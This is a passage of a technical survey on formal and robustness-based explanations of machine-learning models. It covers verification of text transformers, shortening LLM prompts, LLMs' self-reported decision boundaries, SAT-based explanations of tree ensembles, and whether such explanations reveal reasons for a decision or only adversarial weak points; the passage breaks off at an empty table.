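The two studies of stability guarantees avoid the problem of small changes by hiding tokens instead of altering them. Both tested RoBERTa, a 2019 text transformer thousands of times larger than the networks La Malfa and colleagues used.

Xue and colleagues applied multiplicative smoothing to RoBERTa on 2,000 texts from TweetEval, a collection of labelled tweets. They measured how often the prediction was correct and provably would not change if up to r tokens of the full text were hidden. As they hid more tokens during smoothing, RoBERTa's accuracy fell less sharply than that of the ResNet50 image classifier. Jin and colleagues suggest that transformers tolerate hidden tokens because their training already hides some at random.

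The maximum radius of four at λ = 1/8 applies to texts of any length. The guarantee can therefore cover at most a fifth of a 20-token tweet, but only 0.04% of a 10,000-token prompt.

Jin and colleagues estimated stability rates for RoBERTa on 10,653 texts from six TweetEval tasks, including detecting irony and hate speech. Each explanation contained the top 25% of tokens, and each estimate used 150 samples. The methods were harder to tell apart by their stability rates on text than on photographs, where the rates separated LIME and SHAP from the gradient-based methods. Mild smoothing raised the rate more for RoBERTa than for the vision transformer. The RoBERTa test used randomly selected explanations on 200 texts of at least 40 tokens.

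Sampling isn't always necessary for text this short. If an explanation contains 5 of a tweet's 20 tokens, there are only 32,768 combinations of the other 15 to reveal. At 1,000 texts a second, a computer could test them all in about half a minute and show whether the explanation is fully stable. Each additional token doubles the time, so testing every combination becomes impractical at around 40 tokens.

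Researchers can also train a network to produce an explanation along with its prediction. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) does this for image and language classifiers, and reports concise explanations with less computation than methods applied after training. For text, a "mask" token can replace the words outside the explanation. But that token is a baseline value, and training does not prove that the learned explanation is sufficient.

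### How far verifiers get with transformers

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes transformer verification as still "at a very early stage". Much of the difficulty comes from attention, in which the network compares two words by multiplying numbers computed from each. If both words can vary, both factors vary, and the verifier has to bound their product.

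If x and y are each between 0 and 2, their product is at most 2x and at most 2y. When x = 0.5 and y = 2, the product is 1, the first bound gives 1 and the second gives 4. When x = 2 and y = 0.5, the second bound is exact instead. The leading earlier method always used the same bound. Taking the smaller of the two would be tighter, but the number of cases would grow exponentially through the network. Liu and colleagues rewrite the smaller bound using a ReLU, since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), which lets them apply existing efficient approximations for ReLU networks.

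The tests covered ten sentiment analysis models, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of Google's BERT, with 140 verification tasks for each. Each task was to determine whether the prediction can change when the vectors of certain words vary within a radius. The new bounds were more precise than the earlier method's on most tasks. The deletion algorithm runs the same kind of check, and needs only 20 of them for a 20-word sentence. Formal explanations for small text transformers therefore look feasible, although loose bounds could still leave most of a sentence in the explanation.

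These methods are much harder to apply to generative models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a proof for a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but only after changes that included removing the model's normalisation steps and replacing some attention heads with short programs. The proof covered 1,280 prompts and a circuit of three connections that closes quotation marks. It explains the output in terms of the model's internal connections, not the words of the prompt, and the paper explicitly does not aim to verify whole language models.

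Three searches of arXiv in December 2026 found no formal explanation of a model with billions of parameters. The searches covered formal explanations of large language models, minimal sufficient prompts, and verified explanations of BERT-type classifiers. They were short and didn't include the wider web, so such an explanation may still exist.

### Shortening a prompt

A verifier needs the model's weights, and projected gradient descent needs its gradients. Companies offer many language models only through an API that accepts a prompt and returns an answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that such APIs provide neither gradients nor attention weights. The remaining option is to change the prompt and run the model again, which the paper describes as prohibitively expensive for generated text.

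It is also hard to tell whether a perturbation has changed a language model's output, because the model may word its answer differently each time even when the prompt stays the same. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) compares distributions of answers instead. It defines a token's importance as the expected change in the distribution after a small perturbation of that token, divided by the size of the perturbation. This works through an API, but because the measure is an average, it may miss a rare replacement that changes the answer completely.

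Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, come closer to computing a minimal sufficient set for a language model. They took a 1,749-character prompt that uses worked examples to show how to translate requests for Python functions into logical formulas. They shortened it with delta debugging, the search that DD-CAM uses on a network's internal units. They accepted a deletion only if the model still produced the original formulas for two test inputs, and did so again when they repeated the test. The table shows how much of the prompt they could remove. Temperature controls how random the output is.

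| Model | Parameters | Removed at temperature 0 | Removed at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 48.3% | 55.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 63.5% | 72.8% |
| Mistral Small | 24 billion | 38.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 70.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 87.3% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 79.8% | 78.4% |

On average, 65.3% of the prompt was unnecessary for these two inputs. Labels such as "P1" and "C1" remained more often than the passages explaining how one request related to the next. Alfageeh and colleagues found that larger models needed less of the prompt, but size explained only about half of the variation, and six models are too few to say much about its effect.

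A language model accepts a prompt of any length, so this method can delete words instead of replacing them with a baseline value. But the shortened prompts did not always reliably preserve the output. When Alfageeh and colleagues ran each one ten more times at temperature 0, only four of the six models matched the original formulas every time. Mistral Small produced one of the required formulas in only one of the ten runs, although its prompt had passed both earlier checks. The shortened prompts also depended on the model. At temperature 0, the prompt found with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen produced no usable output from any of the other five models.

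Deletion also tests only the effect of removing words, not of replacing them. Suppose a prompt asks a model to assess a loan application and includes a sentence about the applicant's hobbies. Deleting the sentence may leave the decision unchanged, while replacing it with "This applicant has been convicted of fraud" could reverse it. If any replacement were allowed, the explanation for almost every prompt would have to include the whole prompt, since changing a few words is enough to tell the model to give a different answer. A robustness-based explanation of a language model must therefore limit the replacements, for example to synonyms or paraphrases, and define "the same output".

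Both are easier to specify when the model has to choose from a fixed set of answers. A researcher could then keep the explanation's words, use a second model to paraphrase the rest, and look for a version that changes the choice. This would work through an API, and finding such a version would show that the explanation's words are not sufficient to determine the choice.

### Asking the model itself

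Asking the model what would have changed its decision would be far easier. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. In one task, the models predicted from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The others concerned house prices and heart disease.

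Mayne and colleagues first collected each model's prediction for every possible combination of values (1,920 in the income task). From these, they could identify the smallest change that would flip each prediction. They then asked the model to revise the input so that it would have predicted the opposite, and tested the revised input in a new conversation, where the model couldn't see its earlier answer.

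On the income task, 97% of the revisions flipped the prediction when the models were free to make any change. When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would flip it, the share fell to 36%. The models had mostly succeeded in the first test by changing far too much. For example, to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest available value for every feature 46% of the time. Across all models and tasks, the revision was one of the smallest possible in 2.9% of cases when the prompt allowed any change, and in 14.9% when it asked for a minimal one.

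Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of the revisions that had failed still failed under every wording, so the failures were not just random variation. All seven models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better, but the study found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance on this task.

Suppose a model classifies a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high-risk but would switch to low-risk at 128. If it generates the explanation that 110 would have made the patient low-risk, the explanation is true but greatly overstates the change needed. An explanation that 133 would have been enough is false. Both sound equally plausible, and a doctor can tell them apart only by running the model again with the new value.

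The explanation is just more text from the model, and nothing forces it to match what the model would do with a different input. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev et al., 2025) similarly cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not be faithful to its output. Even a correct explanation shows only that one change works. Someone still has to test or rule out the smaller changes to show that none of them would work. A model's suggestion can still be a useful starting point for an attack, because checking it takes only one run.

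The complete list of predictions that Mayne and colleagues collected could also be used to find exact sufficient sets. To check whether education alone is sufficient for a prediction, we could keep education fixed and look up the prediction for every age. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, this check amounts to a proof, even for a model with 70 billion parameters. But the method works only for very small tables. Adding one column with 50 possible values would raise the number of combinations from 1,920 to 96,000, and a single free-text field would make a complete list impossible.

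## How do they fare on tabular data?

A table of loan applicants or patients may have only 20 or 30 columns, about as many as the pixels in one row of an MNIST digit. Tables this small can be used for real decisions in credit, insurance or medical care, whereas small images are usually simplified test problems. Many of these decisions come from tree models, and researchers can compute formal explanations of such models in seconds, without choosing a perturbation radius. Deciding which changes to a table's columns make sense is harder.

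### Exact explanations of tree models

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests, such as whether an applicant's income is below £30,000. A program can check whether a set of columns is sufficient by following every branch that the fixed values leave open and seeing whether they all end in the same class. A random forest takes a majority vote among many trees. Checking each tree separately is not enough for a forest, because a change to one column can affect many votes at once.

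Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, gave this problem to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a list of true-or-false conditions can all hold together. A change in a numeric column can affect a forest's prediction only if the value crosses a threshold in one of the trees. The thresholds divide each column into a limited number of intervals, and the solver needs only one true-or-false variable per interval. Other conditions encode the trees' branches and the vote count. The solver then looks for an input that matches the fixed columns but gets a different majority. If there is none, the fixed columns are sufficient for all possible values of the other columns, however far they are from the original ones. The deletion algorithm repeats this check for each column.

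In one example, three trees predict whether a patient has heart disease. The patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation and chest pain, and weighs 70 kg. Two trees vote "yes". Blocked arteries and chest pain are together sufficient for a "yes" prediction, because with those two values fixed, the same two trees vote "yes" whatever the patient's circulation and weight. If either value could change, the majority could become "no".

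Izza and Marques-Silva tested the method on 32 public datasets, using forests of 100 trees with a maximum depth of three to eight splits. On an ordinary laptop, the average time per explanation was under a second for all but three datasets, and the slowest explanation took 14.6 seconds. The table shows some of the results. Its explanation sizes come from the average number of counterexamples the solver found, since each counterexample means one column has to stay in the explanation.

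| Dataset | Columns | Columns in the explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 6 | 0.04 s |
| Thyroid disease | 21 | 2 | 0.13 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 12 | 0.05 s |
| Spam email | 57 | 18 | 0.11 s |
| Sonar signals | 60 | 36 | 0.09 s |

An explanation that includes 36 of 60 columns is long, but its guarantee is much stronger than FAME's guarantee for traffic signs, which covered only changes of less than three brightness steps.

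Boosted trees are harder to explain because each tree adds a number to a class's score instead of casting a vote. In *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues (2022) used a MaxSAT solver, which looks for the solution with the highest total weight. They had it maximise a rival class's score minus the predicted class's score while the selected columns stayed fixed. If the maximum is negative for every rival class, the selected columns are sufficient. In their example, a model classifies an iris with petals 1.4 cm long as the species setosa, with a score of 0.723. With petal length fixed, versicolor can reach at most 0.641 and virginica stays at −0.416, so petal length alone is sufficient.

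The tests covered 21 datasets with 7 to 60 columns, using models with 50 trees per class, each at most three or four levels deep. Explanations took 3.2 seconds on average and 42 seconds at most, while the slowest explanation from an earlier method took almost 25 minutes. At 3.2 seconds each, explaining a million decisions would take 37 days on one laptop like the one used in the tests, but a lender could divide the work among many computers.

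### When an ensemble becomes too large

Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2023) note in *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Trees* that finding minimal sufficient sets for boosted trees is intractable in general, so no method can be fast for every ensemble. They use a shortcut, which CRIL, their laboratory in France, describes in its software documentation. A program finds the worst score each tree could give, treating the trees separately, and adds these scores. This is fast, and any set that passes this test is sufficient. But one tree might give its worst score to applicants under 25 and another to applicants over 60. The total is then worse than any applicant could receive, and the explanation may contain unnecessary columns. Audemard and colleagues found that these quick explanations also help in computing minimal ones.

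Recent papers differ on how well the exact methods scale. *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* (Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2026) reports that SAT and MaxSAT methods often fail as the trees become deeper and more numerous, and turns to simpler, rule-based models. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) describes its methods as scalable after tests on forests and boosted trees across 31 datasets, with a limit of 300 seconds per explanation.

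The two assessments are compatible, because the trees in the tests were shallow. The boosted trees in the 2026 experiments were at most three or four splits deep, and the trees in the forests at most six. A tree can have 16 endpoints after four splits, 64 after six and 1,024 after ten, so results for 100 shallow trees are weak evidence about an ensemble of several hundred deep ones. The number of classes also matters. The three slowest datasets for random forests had 10, 11 and 26 classes, whereas a decision to approve or refuse a loan has two.

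### How units change a loan explanation

These exact methods don't depend on the units of a column. If a lender converts incomes from pounds to dollars, the thresholds in the trees change with them and the explanation stays the same. But most methods for neural networks use a fixed perturbation radius, which does depend on units.

Suppose a lender computes a score of income − 2 × debt + age ÷ 4, with income and debt in thousands of pounds and age in years, and approves anyone who scores above 30. An applicant aged 40 with an income of £50,000 and a debt of £10,000 scores 50 − 20 + 10 = 40, so the score would have to fall by 10 for the lender to refuse the loan. The table shows how far an adversary could lower the score through each column at ε = 4, first with income in thousands and then with income in tens of thousands. In the second case the weight for income is ten times larger, so every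 applicant's score stays the same.

| Column | Largest fall, income in thousands | Largest fall, income in tens of thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 (£4,000 less) | 40 (£40,000 less) |
| Debt | 8 (£4,000 more) | 8 (£4,000 more) |
| Age | 1 (4 years younger) | 1 (4 years younger) |

The deletion algorithm usually starts with the least influential columns. With income in thousands, it frees age and income, which together put 5 points at risk. Freeing debt as well would raise this to 13, so debt stays fixed and is the explanation. With income in tens of thousands, the algorithm frees age and debt, which together put 9 points at risk, and must fix income. The explanation is now income, although neither the model's decisions nor the applicant has changed.

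Dividing each column by its standard deviation, a measure of how much its values vary, removes the effect of units but makes the explanation depend on the lender's other customers. If ε is half a standard deviation, a lender whose customers' incomes have a standard deviation of £10,000 allows a change of £5,000, while one whose customers' incomes vary more might allow £30,000. It would be better to set each column's radius in real units, for example to the likely error in a reported income or the most a debt might grow in a year. This takes knowledge of lending, and applicants would need to know the radii to interpret the explanation.

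Letting the free columns take any value avoids the problem. If applicants must be at least 18, age can lower this score by at most 5.5 points, while income or debt alone could reverse the decision, so the explanation is income and debt, whatever the units. However, this method allows extreme changes such as losing all income, so the explanation doesn't show how close the decision was. Izza and colleagues describe another option for random forests, limiting how many columns an adversary may change instead of how far each can move.

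### Categories and impossible applicants

Some columns contain categories, such as employed, self-employed or retired, which can't change slightly. A neural network typically receives these as three columns, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the others. A radius of 0.5 would include inputs where an applicant is half retired, and a radius of 1 would include inputs where the applicant is both employed and retired. With trees, a solver can use one true-or-false variable for each category. The encoding by Izza and Marques-Silva allows this, but they left categorical columns out of their experiments because the software that trained their forests couldn't handle them.

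Columns can also depend on one another. Someone who has worked for the same employer for 20 years can't be 25, but a solver that treats the columns as independent may use such a person as a counterexample. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that solver-based methods let users add constraints of this kind. If nobody starts work before 16, fixing 20 years of employment means the applicant is at least 36. In the loan example, age could then lower the score by at most 1 point instead of 5.5.

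Adding a constraint can only remove counterexamples, so a sufficient set stays sufficient, and a smaller set may turn out to be enough. But the proof then applies only to people who satisfy the constraint. "Nobody under 16 has a job" is a fairly safe rule, whereas "people under 25 don't earn over £100,000" would exclude some real applicants.

A correct constraint can also make an explanation misleading. Suppose a table contains both annual and monthly salary, and the model uses only the annual figure. If a constraint sets annual salary to twelve times monthly salary, fixing either column fixes both, so the explanation may name monthly salary, which the model never uses. Without the constraint, the explanation would correctly name annual salary, but the solver's search would also include applicants whose two salaries contradict each other. An analyst should include the constraint to find which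 facts about a real person settle the decision, but leave it out to find which columns the model uses.

### Neural networks and exact Shapley values

There is less evidence about formal explanations of neural networks on tables. De Palma and colleagues illustrate their method with a small network trained on a breast-cancer table with nine columns, using a radius of 0.6 for every column. Even in this example, a basic verifier reached its time limit on two columns, so the ordinary explanation had to include both.

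Verifiers can also make SHAP more precise. A feature's SHAP value is how much revealing its actual value changes the output, averaged over all sets of other features that might already be revealed. The values of hidden features come from a background sample of other rows. With 25 columns, each feature has almost 17 million such sets, so most software estimates the average from a sample of those sets.

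*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) instead computes upper and lower bounds on the exact value. It divides the sets into groups, such as those that include income and those that don't, bounds the feature's effect within each group, and then splits the groups whose bounds are too wide. When the network behaves linearly within a group, the feature has the same effect for every set in it, so that group needs no more splits.

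The method was tested on neural networks trained on public tables, with ten rows explained from each table and a limit of ten minutes. It found exact SHAP values for tables with up to 25 columns, typically taking 20 seconds for a German credit table and 133 seconds for a table of loan defaults. The time also depended on the type of network. On a table of mushrooms, the method took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for one with smooth "tanh" neurons.

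The method bounded each SHAP value to within 10% of the network's output on tables with as many as 60 columns, but not on three tables with fewer than 60. These bounds may be too wide to rank the columns, although Boetius and colleagues call them tight. SHAP values add up to the difference between the network's output for a row and its average output. If 60 columns share that difference, many of their values will be much smaller than 10% of the output, and the bounds may not show whether those values are positive or negative.

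Even an exact SHAP value depends on the background sample. In the loan model, income's SHAP value is the applicant's income minus the sample average, in thousands of pounds. For an applicant earning £50,000, the value is +10 if the average is £40,000 and −10 if it is £60,000, so the same income can count for or against approval. SHAP avoids the problem with units, since rescaling income would change neither value, but someone has to choose the comparison group.

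### From public tables to real decisions

All of these experiments used public datasets, and none took place at a working lender or hospital. The datasets for the tree models had between 59 and 58,000 rows. Their number of columns is realistic for some decisions, so the short running times may well carry over when the trees are similarly shallow. A less realistic choice was that Izza and Marques-Silva changed the standard software to make the trees in a forest vote instead of averaging their probabilities. The 2026 method by Izza and colleagues also covers forests with weighted votes.

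Lenders and insurers may also need to explain a number, such as an interest rate or a premium. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee covers only the predicted class. If a lender refuses applicants whose estimated risk of default is above 50%, an applicant's estimated risk could rise from 5% to 49% without violating the guarantee. In *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Regression Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2023) find conditions that keep a predicted number within a chosen interval. For numeric columns, *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (2025) gives a range of values that preserves the prediction, so an explanation could be "income above £42,000" instead of "income of £50,000".

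Lenders also update their models. Mishra and colleagues describe an applicant who is refused a loan and told that earning 10,000 more would secure approval. If the lender retrains the model before the applicant reapplies, the higher income may no longer be enough. A proof of sufficiency also applies to only one version of the model. The lender could compute a new explanation in seconds for a tree model of the sizes tested, but the applicant may have already spent a year acting on the old one.

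## Do they show the reasons for a decision or only the model's weak points?

A loan applicant can understand an explanation based on income or debt. Explanations of image classifications are based on pixels, and a method that looks for the pixels easiest to exploit may find the network's weak points instead of the reasons for its decision. In that case, someone who wanted to know why the network classified a photograph as a dog would learn only which pixels to change to alter the result.

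An attack can succeed by changing pixels that played no part in the original decision. The usual defence of odd-looking explanations is that a network may rely on patterns people can't see, and a faithful explanation should include those patterns, but this only justifies including pixels that the network used.

### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks often work by altering patterns that really do predict the class. They call a pattern useful if it correlates with the correct class, and robust if it still does after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to the image. The shape of a dog's ears may be both. A faint texture may be useful but non-robust, because a tiny change can reverse it. Standard training rewards any useful pattern, so nothing in it favours ears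 over texture. (Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns "non-robust features", but each one usually involves many pixels.)

To test the idea, the researchers built training sets whose labels look wrong to people. For example, they altered a photograph of a cat slightly until a standard network classified it as a dog, then labelled it "dog", though a person would still see a cat. They trained new networks only on such images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Restricted ImageNet, in the last column, is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

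| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. Under a fixed rule, every altered cat might get the label "dog", so a network that learned from visible shapes would label real cats as dogs and get almost everything wrong. The new network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned patterns that people can't see, and ordinary photographs must contain them. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as networks rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people.

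Some attacks instead exploit blind spots in one network's weights, without adding or removing any pattern found in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs". Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge an earlier example by Preetum Nakkiran, whose perturbations did not carry over to other networks, and a new network could not learn to classify from them. Robustness-based explanations treat bugs and predictive patterns alike, although only the patterns could be part of the reason for a decision. Testing the same perturbation on other networks trained on the same data would help to separate the two, since networks tend to learn similar patterns but not to share the same bugs.

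Non-robust patterns may also be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of them are entangled with patterns people recognise. One example might be the fine grain of fur around a dog's ear, which is a real feature of the dog but would look like noise in a picture of the perturbation.

### Confident predictions from a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found a related problem by hiding pixels instead of altering them. They used SIS, which replaces pixels with the average value over all images and looks for a minimal set of unchanged pixels that keeps the network's confidence above a threshold. On CIFAR-10, less than 5% of the image was enough, on average, for 99% confidence. Using only the best 5% of each image, one ResNet18 reached 94.8% accuracy, about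 as well as it did on whole images. Four people who looked at such fragments of 100 images got 19.2% right.

For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used gradients to hide pixels in batches. An Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.14% of the photograph to reach 90% confidence. The remaining pixels were often outside the object. For a pizza, they followed the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

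Carter and colleagues argue that these fragments contain real statistical signals, because new networks trained only on the fragments did almost as well as networks trained on whole images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 scored 92.5% either way. But a network that had seen the whole image chose which pixels to keep, and its choices may reveal the class. If it tended to keep pixels near the top for aeroplanes and near the bottom for ships, a new network could learn the class from their positions alone. This would also explain why a second ResNet18, trained on whole images but starting from different random weights, classified only 25.8% of the first one's fragments correctly. Carter and colleagues instead suggest that each network relies on different signals, and their results fit both explanations.

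More recent networks need even less of the photograph. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared 15 ImageNet networks using ReX, a tool that sets parts of the photograph to zero and searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the predicted class. The average set covered 23–25% of the image for three Inception networks, but only 5.4% for EVA Giant, a vision transformer with a billion parameters. Kelly and colleagues see this as a possible sign of overfitting and call such large models "myopic". A more favourable explanation is that EVA's pretraining, which hides parts of each image, trained it to recognise objects from fragments.

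Some of the apparent nonsense may also come from a search method that selects scattered pixels when a more sensible set would be enough. On Inception v3, Carter and colleagues found sets covering 9% of the photograph, often near its borders, while Kelly and colleagues found sets covering 24%. Kelly and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which ReX's sets nearly always overlapped the outline a person had drawn around the object.

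All these experiments use a baseline value, so they show what is enough for a prediction on a mostly blank image. They don't show what decided the original prediction, or what would protect it from small changes elsewhere. They still support the objection in one important way, by showing that a network can be confident about fragments people can't recognise.

### What robustness proofs depend on

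A proof might seem less likely than an attack to depend on meaningless pixels. *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2024) tests this by examining the parts of individual proofs. To prove that a prediction stays the same within a given radius of an input, a verifier computes a range of possible values for each neuron in the layer before the output. The paper's method, ProFIt, looks for a few of these neurons that are enough to keep the proof valid when the rest are disconnected. It ranks the neurons by the most each could contribute to the output and tries to discard the bottom half. If the proof then fails, ProFIt keeps the top half and searches the bottom half in the same way.

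Very few neurons were usually enough. For a standard MNIST network with a radius of 0.02, ProFIt kept two of 100 neurons on average, and for a standard CIFAR-10 network with a radius of 0.2/255 it kept 11 of 100. Banerjee and colleagues then mapped the pixels that most affected the range of the top-ranked neuron, and compared four kinds of training:

- **Standard training** gave maps that covered parts of the object but also the background.
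- **Adversarial training**, which trains the network on attacked images, removed some of the background.
- **Certified training** removed most of the background, but also meaningful parts of the object.
- **A combination of the two** removed background while keeping more of the object.

Different verifiers gave the same top neuron in more than 95% of cases, so the differences don't seem to come from the choice of verifier. But Banerjee and colleagues judged the maps by eye, without counting how many pixels fell on the background or asking other people to rate them. They also treated all background pixels as spurious, which is doubtful for handwritten digits. The empty space on the left of a 3 distinguishes it from an 8, so a sensible proof should depend on some of that space. A newer form of certified training gave a sensible map on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. ProFIt can't yet handle ImageNet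 classifiers because it depends on existing verifiers.

### What the network is sensitive to and what it used

Carter and colleagues give the clearest version of the defence, arguing that if a network relies on nonsensical pixels, a faithful method should highlight them, while a method designed to match people's expectations may hide the fault. This is a good argument for using such explanations to find faults. An engineer needs to know that a network recognises traffic lights partly by the sky, and a map that highlights only the traffic light would hide this.

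The argument doesn't show that every pixel an attack exploits was part of the reason for the decision. In the three-feature classifier at ε = 2, {2} is a minimal sufficient set, although feature 2 contributed nothing to the "yes". Fixing feature 2 protects the decision only because an adversary could otherwise make its value negative. Proving that a set is sufficient therefore doesn't establish whether its features were reasons for the decision or only weak points.

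Similarly, an attack on a photograph of a dog may erase a pattern that supported "dog", so the changed pixels contained part of the reason for the original answer. Or it may add a pattern that supports "cat" to a patch of clear sky that had little to do with that answer. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that both are possible. Ordinary photographs contain non-robust patterns for their own class, which an attack could erase, and the altered cat photographs had gained patterns for "dog".

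Replacing the selected pixels with many ordinary alternatives, such as patches from other photographs, can distinguish these cases. If confidence usually falls, the network was probably using the original pixels. If ordinary replacements make little difference but an adversarial one flips the decision, the pixels are a weak point. This test again raises the problem of choosing replacement values, but some choice is unavoidable because saying that the network "used" a pixel means comparing it with something else that could have been there. The Insertion and Deletion tests are crude versions of this check.

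*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) similarly distinguishes pixels a prediction is sensitive to from pixels that are enough to preserve it. It found that two modern networks, ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, often relied on different parts of the same photograph, although the selected parts preserved both networks' outputs about equally well. An explanation of one network's answer may therefore be wrong for another network that gives the same answer.

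### Does robust training solve the problem?

If non-robust patterns cause the problem, training could discourage networks from using them. In adversarial training, an attack alters each image before the network learns from it, so patterns that a small change can reverse stop being useful. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that the gradients of networks trained this way followed edges and other visible parts of the image, while those of standard networks looked like noise. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) saw the same effect with randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over noisy copies of the image. When a network is close to linear, Greedy-AS and EVA rank pixels much as the gradient does, so their maps should become clearer too.

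*Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review, points out that the early evidence came mostly from looking at pictures and says that a proper test would need human subjects. Carter and colleagues found that an adversarially robust CIFAR-10 network still made confident predictions from tiny, meaningless image fragments. Robust training makes a network less sensitive to small changes, but it doesn't stop the network from relying on the background.

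Too much robustness can also make a network's gradients less meaningful. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) measured how closely gradients resembled the changes that would make an image more typical of the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the resemblance grew with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. Excessively robust networks also showed less resemblance and lower accuracy on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. This fits with the loss of meaningful pixels that Banerjee and colleagues saw after certified training.

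*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) still relies on the 2018 finding, citing it as a reason to use a robust classifier to guide an image generator. It also describes Srinivas and Fleuret's earlier result that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its accuracy stays the same. For example, adding the same quantity, computed from the image, to every class's score changes each score's gradient but not the winning class. The distance to the nearest image that the model would classify differently also stays the same, which gives robustness-based explanations an advantage over maps of a single score's gradient.

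Banerjee and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks are less accurate than standard ones, and that certified training lowers accuracy further. Durand (2025), in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, attacked published networks from a leading family of certified training methods. On CIFAR-10, the best of them classified 69% of images correctly under attacks that changed each pixel by up to two brightness steps, and 37% under attacks of up to eight. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the best result was 28% at a single step. These networks are more accurate on images that haven't been attacked, but the figures show that robust training is still far from solving the problem for ordinary photographs.

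Robust training can also leave an explanation empty, as happens at ε = 1 in the three-feature classifier. Durand therefore counts a network as explainable on an image only if the set of features that can safely vary is neither empty nor complete. Reducing the radius makes the proof easier but leaves more images with an empty explanation.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* trained an ImageNet network to explain each prediction by selecting a set of pixels, while an attack varied the others by up to 0.12. The sets averaged 0.46% of the input, or about 230 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph, and had a faithfulness score of 81%. A set this small can keep a prediction unchanged only if such changes to the other 99.5% of the photograph hardly affect the network's output. The size of the set therefore mostly reflects the network's robustness,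 and doesn't mean that the network needs only 230 pixels to recognise a dog.

Durand proposes training networks to be robust to changes in only some of the pixels. Partway through training, the method ranks each image's pixels by gradient. It then leaves the top-ranked pixels unperturbed and trains the network to resist changes to the rest. Preliminary results suggest a better trade-off between keeping explanations small and finding non-trivial ones for more images. But if the early gradients rank background pixels highest, this training may preserve the network's dependence on them.

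### What the radius leaves out

A proof applies only to changes within the radius, and many realistic changes are far outside it. Suppose light fog mixes 10% white into a photograph. A black pixel then brightens by about 25 steps out of 255, while the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 proofs described earlier was 16 steps. Fog also changes every pixel, including those in the explanation, and a proof of sufficiency holds only if those pixels stay unchanged. If a different scanner brightened the whole image by even one step, such a proof would no longer apply.

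Removing or replacing an object changes the image even more. Someone may want to know whether a network would detect a traffic light if the sky were replaced by a brick wall, but no image within a small radius of the original contains a wall. Most of the images the proof covers look like the original with faint speckles, which a camera is unlikely to produce.

When Carter and colleagues tested a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 images with everyday corruptions such as noise and motion blur, its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 75.1%. Hiding a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing raised accuracy on the corrupted images to 80.4% and lowered it on clean images by only one percentage point.

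A verifier could in principle use a more relevant set of changes, such as every image made by blending the original with 0% to 30% white to simulate fog. This could prove that the model's decision holds under that simulated fog, but it wouldn't identify important pixels, because the fog changes all of them together.

### Many explanations, and often large ones

Explanations that protect against every change within a radius tend to be large. The table compares them with sets found by blanking the rest of the image. The last row comes from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), which applied ReX to three networks.

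| Method or study | Images and network | What happens to the other pixels | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
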